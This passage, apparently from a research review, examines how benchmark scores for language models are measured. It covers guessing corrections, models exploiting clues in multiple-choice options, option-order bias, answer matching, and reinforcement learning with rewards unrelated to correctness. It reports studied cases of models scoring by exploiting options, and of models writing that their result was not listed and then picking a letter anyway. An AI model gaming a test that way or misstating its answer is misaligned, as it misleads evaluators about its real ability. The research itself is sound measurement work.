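Teachers have the same problem when they compare students' answers before and after a course. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Adjusting for guessing and applying a statistical test*, derived a correction that removes more forgetting than the one Harmon and colleagues use. Someone who doesn't know an answer and never learns it has to guess again on the second test. On a four-option test, they then have a 75% chance of being wrong, which is usually much higher than their overall error rate.

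This matters even for a model that hasn't changed. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses at random on the rest, which gets it another 10%. On a second attempt with fresh guesses, it misses three quarters of those lucky answers, so 7.5% of the test appears forgotten. The formula of Harmon and colleagues removes only 3 percentage points, leaving 4.5% of the test wrongly counted as forgotten.

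If R is the share of questions answered correctly both times, Smith and Wagner's estimate is

forgotten = k × (k × F + BT + R − 1)/(k − 1)²

Swapping F and BT gives the share learned. In the example where accuracy rose from 70% to 72%, R is 62%, so the corrected shares are about 1.8% forgotten and 4.4% learned, compared with 5.2% and 7.2% before the correction. Among 3,255 students who took a national microeconomics test before and after a course, an average of 15% of answers went from right to wrong, and the correction lowered this figure to about 5%.

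Both methods assume that guesses before and after training are independent, but models often choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they guessed independently and evenly among the wrong options. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question agreed on the wrong option 87% of the time.

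An assistant is also built from its base model, so the two probably make many of the same guesses. A repeated guess can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so both corrections may subtract too much. If the model in the example repeated every guess that training didn't affect, chance would explain none of the 8% raw forgetting. Smith and Wagner's 1.8% and the raw 8% are therefore both possible estimates of forgetting from the same answers.

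One model pair offers a rough check. INTELLECT-2 is a further-trained version of QwQ-32B, and Harmon and colleagues suspect the extra training hardly changed it. After their correction, it had lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. If an unchanged model of that ability guessed independently each time on four-option tests, it should still show losses and gains of about 3% each. The lower figures suggest the two models often made the same guesses, although not all the tests had four options.

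Option exploitation can also make guesses succeed more often than one time in k. If guesses are independent, luck would explain all the forgetting at a success rate of F/(1 − BT − R) (Smith and White, 2021, *On Guessing*). In the example, this is 0.08/0.28, or 28.6%, so a model that guessed right 29% of the time instead of 25% might have forgotten nothing.

When the guessing rate is uncertain, Smith and White suggest assuming that nobody forgets anything, because real losses seem rare among students. *Guessing and Forgetting* (Cor and Sood, 2016) makes the same assumption for tests given a short time apart. This assumption is reasonable for students on a short course, but it would be circular in a study of whether post-training makes models forget.

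Repeating the tests helps with some of these problems. Harmon and colleagues ran each test at least three times with random sampling, then calculated a second measure from questions on which pairs of runs agreed both before and after training. The overall trends were the same. The second measure removes guesses that vary from run to run, but if a model guesses B every time, its correct guesses still count as knowledge.

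Several trained copies of a model can miss the same questions by chance, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real loss than it appears. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, four trained copies all missed 440 MMLU questions that their base model had answered correctly. The base model scored 77%. If it guessed evenly among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, about 1,060 of its correct answers were lucky. Four copies guessing independently on those questions would all miss about 32% of them, or 335. Luck could therefore account for roughly three quarters of the shared losses.

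### Different prompts for base and tuned models

Even a perfect correction for guessing would not remove the effect of using different prompts. Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few worked examples, solely to teach the answer format. They gave tuned models no examples, but told them to reason step by step and end with a letter in a fixed form. On MMLU, the base models' examples contained no reasoning, so only the tuned models were prompted to work through the problem.

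That difference could produce gains in mathematics without any training. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), a study of prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, reports that most of their benefit on MMLU comes from items where the question or the response contains an equals sign. On other items the benefit is small or absent. Seven of the nine tests in the "maths with options" group are MMLU subjects.

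Comparisons that start from a tuned model avoid this problem, because both versions get the same kind of prompt. In the table, scores on maths questions with options gain 15.9% and 22.5% when post-training starts from the base model, but about 10% when it starts from the tuned one. The training differed too, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

The free-response gains of 32.2% and 37.5% are better evidence of improved problem-solving, because both versions had the same kind of prompt and there were no options to exploit. But they don't show that the ability was new. The s1.1 model gained 32.2% after training on a small data set, which may mostly have taught it to make fuller use of mathematics it had already learned.

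Some of the apparent forgetting may also be knowledge that the model still has but fails to use. Corrected for guessing, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on the knowledge group fell from 69.4% as a base model to 61.3% after instruction tuning, then rose to 71.2% after the small amount of reasoning training that produced s1.1. So little training is unlikely to have retaught the model all the facts it seemed to have lost, although longer reasoning may have helped with tasks such as counting objects. Accuracy on the culture group kept falling, from 78.9% to 62.1% and then to 56.7%.

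Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure of forgetting can include knowledge that a model still has but no longer shows, and that gains often reflect better elicitation. They attribute much of the gain from reasoning training on base models to improved instruction following. When they tested code-trained base models without worked examples, they measured a lot of forgetting, partly because the models put their answers inside code. Much of it disappeared when they added examples. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21.4% overall, but it often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Using another language model to extract the answers made this model less of an outlier and left the general trends unchanged, but extraction can only recover answers that the model actually gave.

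A more direct way to separate elicitation from learning is to test which facts the model can recall before training it. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses several few-shot prompts for each fact. A fact counts as highly known if the model answers correctly under every prompt and unknown if it never does. After training on both kinds, better accuracy on known facts shows that the model has adapted to the task, while better accuracy on unknown facts shows new learning. A decline on known facts left out of the training shows forgetting. The method works best for isolated facts, such as the capital of a state, because a model that fails a mathematics problem under every short prompt might still solve it with longer reasoning.

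## Experiments that change the test and leave the model alone

Researchers can take one finished model and change the test, instead of comparing a base model with an assistant. Someone who can work out how many whole numbers there are from 25 through 100 will answer 76 with or without a list of options, and will still choose 76 if it moves from B to D. If a model's score depends heavily on whether options are listed or how they are ordered, the score reflects something besides the knowledge or reasoning the test is meant to measure.

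### Taking the options away

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models, including 11 reasoning models, on questions from 15 benchmarks such as MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The table shows the main conditions.

| Condition | What the model sees | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The options, without the question | Clues in the options alone |
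| Question with options | Both, before it starts reasoning | Ability to answer, plus any help from the options |
| Free answer | The question, without options | Ability to produce the answer |
| Free reasoning, then options | The options, only after it has worked on the question | Ability to produce the answer and match it to a letter |
| "None of the above" | Options in which this phrase replaces one of the originals | How well the model copes when the right answer may be missing |

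To create the free-answer versions, Raman and colleagues dropped questions that refer to their own options, such as those with "Which of the following". This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. Their main comparison uses only questions whose answers a program can check, such as numbers and formulas, so it is better evidence about calculation than about recalling facts.

They define exploitation as

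E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is accuracy with the options in view, A_FT is accuracy on free answers and k is the number of options. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test and 60% on free answers. Its multiple-choice score is 55 points above chance. Its free answers predict 0.60 × 0.75, or 45 points above chance, so E is 10 points.

Rearranged, the formula compares the multiple-choice score with A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k, the expected score of a model that answers the questions it can and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. In the example, that score would be 70%. Ruling out two wrong options on every remaining question before guessing would account for exactly the extra ten points.

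E also includes anything that lowers the free-answer score, such as the strict grading used here. The grading program rounds the correct answer to the number of decimal places in the model's answer and requires an exact match. If the key says 3.14, a model that answers 3.1416 gets no credit, although it would easily have picked 3.14 from a list.

The models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models. Adding the expected benefit of random guessing to the free-answer scores did not close the gap for most models. E was generally higher for reasoning models. Among them, it did not rise with size, and the three highest values came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters.

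That last result is partly a ceiling effect. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options, so the stronger ones had little left to gain. OpenAI's o3 answered 77.3% of the questions correctly without the options, so even a perfect multiple-choice score on a four-option test would give it an E of only 17 points.

A model that calculates a wrong value can still answer correctly by choosing the nearest option. This explained about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, and 86% of such cases for Gemma-3 12B, which is not a reasoning model.

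It also mattered whether models saw the options before or after reasoning. When they reasoned before seeing the options and then had to reply with a single letter, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their scores on free answers. Raman and colleagues found that all but one model did better when they saw the options from the start, even after subtracting what each model could score from the options alone. Most reasoning models can't reply without reasoning again, so this comparison covers only the non-reasoning models and Qwen3, which lets testers switch reasoning off.

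*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes behaviour that would produce this pattern. Models usually try to solve a multiple-choice question as if it had no options. If their result isn't listed, they try again or go through the options one at a time. The list therefore lets a model detect mistakes that a user with the same problem usually could not point out.

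### Recent models with and without options

More recent models show the same gap on calculation problems. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 670 problems in atmospheric science. In one version the model chose from four options, and in the other it wrote a program to compute the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% when writing a program, and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% and 49.6%.

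Ran and colleagues then corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing and accepted any computed answer within 20% of the correct one. The gap was still 20 to 39 points. Their correction divides by (k − 1)/k, whereas Raman and colleagues multiply by it, so these gaps are about 15 to 29 points on the scale of E.

Some of the gap came from faulty answer keys. The researchers flagged 19 of the 67 templates used to generate the problems, and without these the gap fell to between 12 and 27 points (an E of about 9 to 20). Multiple choice hides such faults because a model can still get the point by picking the option nearest its result. In some responses, the model wrote that its computed value was not among the options and then chose a letter anyway. Having to write a program probably wasn't the main obstacle for the stronger models, since on another set of problems, answering in prose changed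 their scores by only about three points or less.

A similar gap on other kinds of question can be much weaker evidence of exploitation. On *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test of understanding tutoring videos, two models scored between 56% and 60% with the options and about 12 points lower without them. A model that answers 46% of questions correctly without options, and guesses among four options on the rest, should gain 13.5 points from guessing alone. E is therefore slightly below zero, so the drop is not evidence of exploitation.

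*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports gaps between multiple-choice and free-response scores of about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o-mini on questions about one day's news. The multiple-choice version had five options, so a model that could answer half the questions freely would gain ten points by guessing on the other half. The differences between the models suggest that the weakest one relied most on the answer options.

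### Hiding the question

Testers can also show a model the options and hide the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four models on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that baseline.

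The check for memorisation gave models the question with either four blank options or the correct answer in all four places. Only a model that remembered the right letter could do well, and none clearly did. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the letters, but a model might still recognise the wording of a memorised answer when it appears among others.

In the experiment by Raman and colleagues, every reasoning model scored higher than every non-reasoning model when given only the answer options. Qwen3 32B did best, at 13 points above chance. Some non-reasoning models scored below chance because features of the options led them to wrong answers.

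Chandak and colleagues measured how much information the options contain about the answer by training Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. On items it had not seen in training, the model scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on a version of HellaSwag designed to remove clues in the options.

How exploitable MMLU-Pro appears depends on the method. Raman and colleagues put MMLU and MMLU-Pro on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score, and found that nearly all the non-reasoning models exploited MMLU-Pro less than MMLU. On the same scale, the trained classifier scores 0.19 on MMLU and 0.34 on MMLU-Pro. The likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, and a model trained on those items can learn how machine-written options differ from the originals.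 An ordinary model has had less opportunity to learn this. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options.

RLHF gave GPT-4 a large gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but models can also score well on this test without seeing the questions. Raman and colleagues cite work by Turner and Kurzeja in which a simple decision tree scored almost 80% this way, and Chandak and colleagues scored 83% on a revised version with two options per question. GPT-4's gain could therefore have come partly from clues in the options, although OpenAI's results don't show that it did.

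### Filtering out the clues

One remedy is to delete any question that a model can answer from its options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested this on 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov removed the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance.

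Stronger models could still answer many of them. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Ovcharov subtracted the score each model would get from its preference for certain letters alone, which left 26.5 points for GPT-5.6, 24.0 for Gemini, 10.5 for GPT-5.4 and 8.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other 14 models had 3.1 points or less left.

The exam's questions and answers had been public since July 2024, so the models might have memorised them. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so nearly word for word in 8.6% of cases, which suggests some exposure. But it was no better at answering those items with the question hidden, so memory doesn't seem to explain its score.

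How well a model scores without the question depends more on the wording of the options than on the subject. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, the options are references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on LEXam when they saw only the options.

### What models do with the options

In Raman and colleagues' data, reasoning models exploit options more than other models do, but extended reasoning may not be the cause, because the two groups also differ in their base models and training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) made a closer comparison in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* by running the same 12 models with and without reasoning on three benchmarks. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when the models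 saw the question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason more in the options-only condition added little accuracy.

Ovcharov found much the same for Sonnet 4.6. Telling it to reason step by step raised its score from 73.8% to 80.5% when it could see the question. When it couldn't, its score went from 34.3% to 38.8%, a difference that could be random variation. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, stayed close to chance without the question. The strongest models seem to beat chance without the question because of what they have learned rather than how long they reason.

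Some of what models use is a test-taking trick. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

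Other strategies draw on knowledge of the subject. In the Ukrainian exam, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option says "various" instead of "minor". A model that knows the civil code can recognise the legal phrase without seeing the question. This is real knowledge of law, though it isn't the same as being able to answer the question.

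Models that see only the answer options may also reconstruct the question from them. Balepur and colleagues (2025) examined 180 reasoning traces from three models that answered ARC questions this way. The models used shallow clues, but they also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and guessed at the missing question. When a model stated a guess, it matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if the model then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Traces that relied on shallow clues were more likely to end in a wrong answer on ARC, though not detectably so on MMLU.

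A written trace may not describe how a model reached its answer. In one of several checks by Balepur and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly predicted the model's choice from the trace alone more than 90% of the time. This shows that the traces are consistent with the answers but doesn't prove that the traces caused them.

Eliminating wrong options also appears to be partly separate from finding the right one. Ma and Du (2023), in *PoE*, had a small instruction-tuned model discard the option it rated lowest and then choose from the rest. Over eight reasoning tasks, the model kept the right option 91.9% of the time (discarding one of four options at random would keep it 75% of the time) but finally chose it only 68.7% of the time. The model could thus often rule out a wrong option even when it failed to pick the right one.

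A positive E shows that the options helped the model, but not that it answered without using knowledge of the subject. Some of the help comes from partial knowledge, which Messick's framework would count as relevant, and some comes from exploiting superficial features of the options. The car-engine test separates the two one item at a time, by changing such a feature and checking whether the model's choice changes with it.

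### "None of the above"

A model that depends on recognising the right answer should have trouble when that answer is missing. Raman and colleagues replaced the right option with "none of the above" in one of every k questions, where k is the number of options per question, and replaced a wrong option in the rest. A model that always chose "none of the above" would therefore score no better than chance.

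This reduced the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3 when the question was hidden. Part of the reduction came from the reasoning models' overuse of "none of the above", which they chose 56% of the time though it was right only 25% of the time. Their traces suggest they treated the task as a trick question.

In another version, models worked on the question freely before seeing the altered options. The reasoning models mostly scored 2 to 15 points lower than on the ordinary test. The largest DeepSeek R1 model tested chose "none of the above" 58% of the time when it was right and avoided it 94% of the time when it was wrong. QwQ-32B chose it only 36% of the time when it was right. These models often chose a wrong option when the correct answer was not listed.

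A model that miscalculates may still get credit on this test by choosing "none of the above" when its result isn't listed. The test is useful for exposing reliance on the listed options, but it is a poor way to estimate a model's knowledge of the subject.

### Order and letters

Moving the right answer to another position can change a model's score drastically, even though the question's content stays the same. In *ProverbEval* (2024), Llama 3 8B chose the right meaning of English proverbs about 50% of the time when the options were in random order. It scored 89% when the right answer was always A and 24% when it was always D, the last option. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) also found that option order affected the scores of stronger models of the time, GPT-4 and InstructGPT.

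Option order matters most when a model is unsure. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024) tried all six orders of three options. Llama 3 70B gave the same answer every time on 90% of questions, and Yi-34B on 49.4%. Order had a significantly smaller effect on questions that the models answered correctly.

Researchers disagree about whether models prefer the letter or the position. Ovcharov cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that 20 models preferred particular option labels and traced this to extra probability the models assign to the letters themselves. Changing the labels should change any preference that comes only from the letters. Sonnet 4.6, guessing without the question, chose the first option about 9% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or numbers. Its preference for the last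 option did vary with the labels, so both causes may contribute.

Testers can separate a preference for certain positions from real use of the options by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say and chooses each position with a fixed probability, its four accuracies equal those probabilities. They therefore add up to 100% and average 25%, however strongly the model favors one position. Ovcharov ran this test on 400 items with the question hidden. Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the right answer in first place and 65% with it in last place, but its average was 36%, so it was using the content as well. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any position and averaged 50%.

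This matters for before-and-after comparisons because post-training can change which letter a model favours when it guesses. In Ovcharov's filtered set, the right answer is A for 29.0% of items and D for 22.3%. A model that always guessed D before training and A afterwards would gain 6.7 points on the questions it couldn't answer, without learning anything. If those questions made up 40% of the test, its overall score would rise by 2.7 points. Testers can remove this effect by averaging scores over several orderings of the options, but clues in the options' wording would remain.

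### Grading free answers

Free-form answers avoid all these problems if the grading is reliable. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model answers without seeing options and a second model judges whether the response means the same as the reference answer. Comparing a response with a reference is easier than judging its correctness without one, because the judge doesn't have to solve the problem.

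They measured how well several methods agreed with the true grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On hard mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, matching scored 0.97 even with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. A much larger judge, DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.72 without a reference answer. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors gave credit to a model that couldn't produce the answer. Cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities of the full answer texts, scored 0.07. It hides the options from the model but also prevents it from working through the problem.

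For questions answered in words, the researchers hand-graded 800 responses each for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Matching agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested scored about 60%.

Many multiple-choice questions don't work as free-response questions, because the options show how specific the answer should be. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions for being unsuitable, which left a larger share from science and mathematics. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same reduced set in both formats. They also did not test whether a model could get credit from the judge by giving vague answers or listing several.

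Overly literal grading can exaggerate the gap between formats even when the questions are good. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) graded free answers about videos against the text of the correct option, so a model could lose credit for describing the right event differently. The judge rated answers from 0 to 100, and the gap between the formats grew steadily as the pass mark rose. Because the gap depends so much on the pass mark, it is not a precise measure of exploitation.

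### When multiple choice is fair, or too harsh

A benchmark can still be useful for comparing models even if its options contain clues. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) describes a test in which two questions share options but have different answers, so a model that ignores the question can't get both right. Models ranked almost the same on this test as on the original, with a rank correlation near 0.9.

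Chandak and colleagues, by contrast, found that several models changed rank when they had to write their own answers. The two results are compatible because the paired questions remove only the benefit of answering from the options alone. A model can still use the list to check its work or eliminate answers, and requiring it to write its own answer removes that help too. Neither result helps much in comparing a base model with its assistant, where the question is how far the score has moved rather than which model scores higher.

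Adding answer options makes little difference on some tasks. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.98% to 98.98% when the number of options rose from 4 to 100. A model that could only rule out half the wrong options would have done far worse with 100, so elimination can't explain that score.

Answer options can also hurt performance. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on stories about what characters believe about each other's beliefs. When the researchers removed the options, reasoning models improved substantially, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. With the options shown, the reasoning models often stopped following the story step by step and looked for reasons to support one option or another. A multiple-choice score would therefore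 have understated what the reasoning models could do, and E would have been negative.

### Base and tuned versions on altered tests

Raman and colleagues tested no base models, so their results show exploitation in finished models but not that post-training caused it. Some of it probably comes earlier. One of the four models in the 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues was Phi-2, which Microsoft released without instruction tuning or RLHF. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark failed to beat the baseline, so Phi-2 beat it on at least two of the three benchmarks.

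Takizawa, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025) tested the base and tuned versions of four models in *MCQFormatBench*. They altered 600 MMLU questions in various ways and put five worked examples in each prompt. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy, with the base version first.

| Model | Written letter | Most probable option | Written letter, options shuffled | Written letter, with misleading sentence |
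|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.2 / 82.8 | 80.2 / 83.7 | 80.7 / 83.3 | 47.2 / 81.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.7 / 59.5 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 68.0 / 58.8 | 26.7 / 41.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 71.7 / 42.2 | 72.5 / 72.7 | 75.0 / 37.5 | 41.0 / 34.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.5 / 50.3 | 65.7 / 55.8 | 68.5 / 47.5 | 33.5 / 23.8 |

Tuning lowered Mixtral's score by almost 30 points when the model was scored by the letters it wrote, but not at all when it was scored by its probabilities. The apparent loss therefore came from how the model answered or how the software read its answers. For tuned models other than GPT-4, the software took the last option letter in the response, which may not be the intended answer if the model goes on to explain itself. Mistral 7B still lost ten points when scored by its probabilities, so some of its loss may be real.

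Shuffling the options changed most of the averages only slightly, and the tuned versions were no steadier than the base ones. However, Takizawa and colleagues cite a second 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, *Look at the Text*, which found that the answers tuned models write vary less with the prompt, and favour particular options less, than answers read from their probabilities. These written answers can still be wrong or hard for software to read.

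The misleading sentence had the form "73% of people believe that B is correct". It lowered the score of the base version of Llama 3 70B by 33 points and that of the tuned version by less than two. The drop was smaller after tuning for all four models, but the tuned versions of the two Mistral-family models still ended up with lower scores than their base versions, and a model with a lower starting score has less room to drop. Post-training apparently made the largest model better at ignoring an irrelevant hint, which is a legitimate improvement in test-taking.

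These tests don't measure exploitation, because the models always saw the question and the options together. To find out whether post-training increased it, a tester would need free-answer scores for both versions as well. The definition of E then splits a change in the multiple-choice score exactly:

change in A_MC = (k − 1)/k × change in A_FT + change in E

Suppose post-training raises a model's score on a four-option test from 70% to 80% and its free-answer score from 50% to 60%. The better free answers account for only 7.5 points of the rise, because random guessing would already have gotten a quarter of the newly answered questions right. The other 2.5 points come from greater use of the options. If the free-answer score had stayed at 50%, all ten points would have come from greater use of the options.

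E can also rise without exploitation, when a model learns to express its answers as letters. A base model that can answer half the questions in free-response form but chooses letters at random scores 25% on the multiple-choice test, which gives an E of −37.5 points. Teaching it to give its answers as letters would raise E to zero. A tester can recognise this case by running both versions of the model on the options alone, where learning to use letters should not lift a score above chance.

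Training can teach a model to exploit the answer options. Chandak and colleagues' classifier went from 23% to 41% accuracy on MMLU-Pro's options alone after training on similar ones. But that training hid the questions and rewarded only exploiting the options, whereas ordinary post-training usually shows the model the question too. In a 2025 study closer to ordinary practice, Balepur and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5 3B to answer multiple-choice questions. One learned from correct answers, and the other learned by reinforcement and wrote out its reasoning. Both beat chance with the options alone. Reinforcement learning gave better results when the model could see the question, but it had no large advantage when the model couldn't. Both versions started from an instruction-tuned model, so the experiment compares two kinds of further training and doesn't measure what the model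 had learned from instruction tuning.

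## Experiments that train the answer format without the subject matter

Changing a test can show how a finished model reaches its score, but not which part of its training produced that score. To find out, researchers can change the training instead. They remove whatever could teach the model about the subject, keep whatever teaches it the answer format, and measure how much of the usual gain remains.

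In the earlier example, more readable answers alone raised a model's score from 49.0% to 68.6%. If full post-training also raises the share of items the model can answer without guessing from 60% to 65%, the score reaches 72.3%. A copy of the model trained only on the answer format would get 84% of the full gain.

This kind of experiment shows how large a gain format training alone can produce, but it can't show how much more a longer or larger training run would add. Gains from format stop once nearly every answer is readable, which can happen very early, while a model can keep learning the subject. Format may therefore explain almost all of the gain in a small experiment and very little of it in a full-scale run.

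### Instructions without their meaning

Kung and Peng (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 English tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples, and tested it on 119 others.

One version of the training removed the meaning from the task definitions. Classification tasks kept only the list of permitted answers, and other tasks had no definition at all. In another version, the worked example in each prompt gave a wrong answer in the right format.

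Models trained with stripped definitions scored almost as well as models trained with the originals. Misleading examples worked about as well as correct ones with up to 50 training instances (questions with their answers) per task, and slightly worse with 200. But in both versions the model was still trained to produce correct answers. The experiment removed the meaning of the instructions but left much of the subject matter in place, so it can't show by itself that format caused the gain.

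A random-guessing baseline provides better evidence. With one training instance per task, the share of classification answers in a permitted form rose from 27% to 97%, and the share that exactly matched the right answer rose from 12.78% to 43%. Choosing at random among the permitted answers scores 42.6%, so learning the format and guessing is enough to produce almost all of the 30-point gain.

This doesn't prove that the trained model was guessing, but its accuracy on readable answers also suggests that it was. About 47% of the answers in a permitted form were right before training (12.78/27), and about 44% were right afterwards (43/97). The comparison is rough, because the untrained model may have given readable answers mainly on the easier tasks.

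With 200 instances per task, the exact-match score reached 52%, about nine points above guessing. A larger model, LLaMA-7B, rose from 4.4% to 59.2% after training with the original definitions and to 56.6% with the stripped ones. Both results are at least 14 points above guessing, so format can't fully explain the larger model's gains. Kung and Peng did not test models above 7 billion parameters or models trained with RLHF.

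They also showed that answer format can reverse the ranking of two models. T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34.0% on the classification tasks, which is worse than guessing, because only 65% of its answers were in a permitted form. The T5 model, trained on ten instances per task, scored 44.3%. When the researchers forced both models to choose from the permitted answers, T0 scored 51.3% and the T5 model scored 47.1%.

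### Rewards that say nothing about the right answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards allows a cleaner version of the experiment, because the researcher decides what earns a reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. They tested the copies on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with free-form answers. The original model scored 49.4%.

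| Reward | Responses that earn it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each response with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with something inside an answer box | 13.8 |

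The answer box is a typesetting command that draws a frame around the final result, and the model's standard instructions call for it. Rewarding the model for using the box, whatever it contained, produced 47% of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. But random rewards produced a larger gain than the format reward did, even though they didn't favour boxed answers, so something besides the use of the box must have changed.

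Shao and colleagues found that the model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% or more.

That shift alone can't explain the whole gain from random rewards. If accuracy had stayed the same both for answers with code and for answers without it, raising the share of code answers to 90% would have lifted the score from 49.4% to 57.6%, about 8 of the 21 points. The model must also have become more accurate on at least one of the two kinds of answer. This is a problem for the whole design, because a reward that depends only on format, or on nothing at all, can still change how a model reasons.

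### Why random rewards might work

Random rewards should not push a model in any particular direction. The training method samples several responses to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, but it limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. Shao and colleagues explain the result by arguing that this limit biases training towards behaviour the model already shows often. Random rewards would then strengthen habits from pretraining, such as reasoning in code, without teaching anything new.

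The effect depends heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model, also improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with spurious rewards. A researcher who tested only Qwen models could easily have concluded that training with a spurious reward had taught them mathematics.

Another possible explanation is contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first part of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. To avoid this problem, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations that it could not have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and incorrect ones produced small, unstable gains or none.

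Results on the AIME, a mathematics competition, also fit this explanation. On the 2024 problems, Shao and colleagues measured gains of 15.3 points with correct rewards, 10.3 with the format reward and 10.2 with random rewards. On the 2025 problems, which were newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

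But contamination may not explain everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of how spurious rewards can help even without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work in which the bias from the update limit was too small to matter. In that work, some models outside the Qwen family improved, apparently because they were already strong. The review describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

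*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that a model's starting point matters more than its family. Two versions of a model trained on identical responses with identical random rewards changed by different amounts. Training an OLMo model on meaningless strings of tokens also had sharply different results depending on whether the strings came with a request to solve a mathematics problem. On this account, random-reward training helps when the model can already produce useful behaviour and the prompt brings it out, which would make the gain a case of elicitation.

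All of this evidence concerns mathematics problems without answer options. It shows that a large gain can occur without any information about the right answers, but not how much of a gain on MMLU has the same cause.

### Base models that started too low

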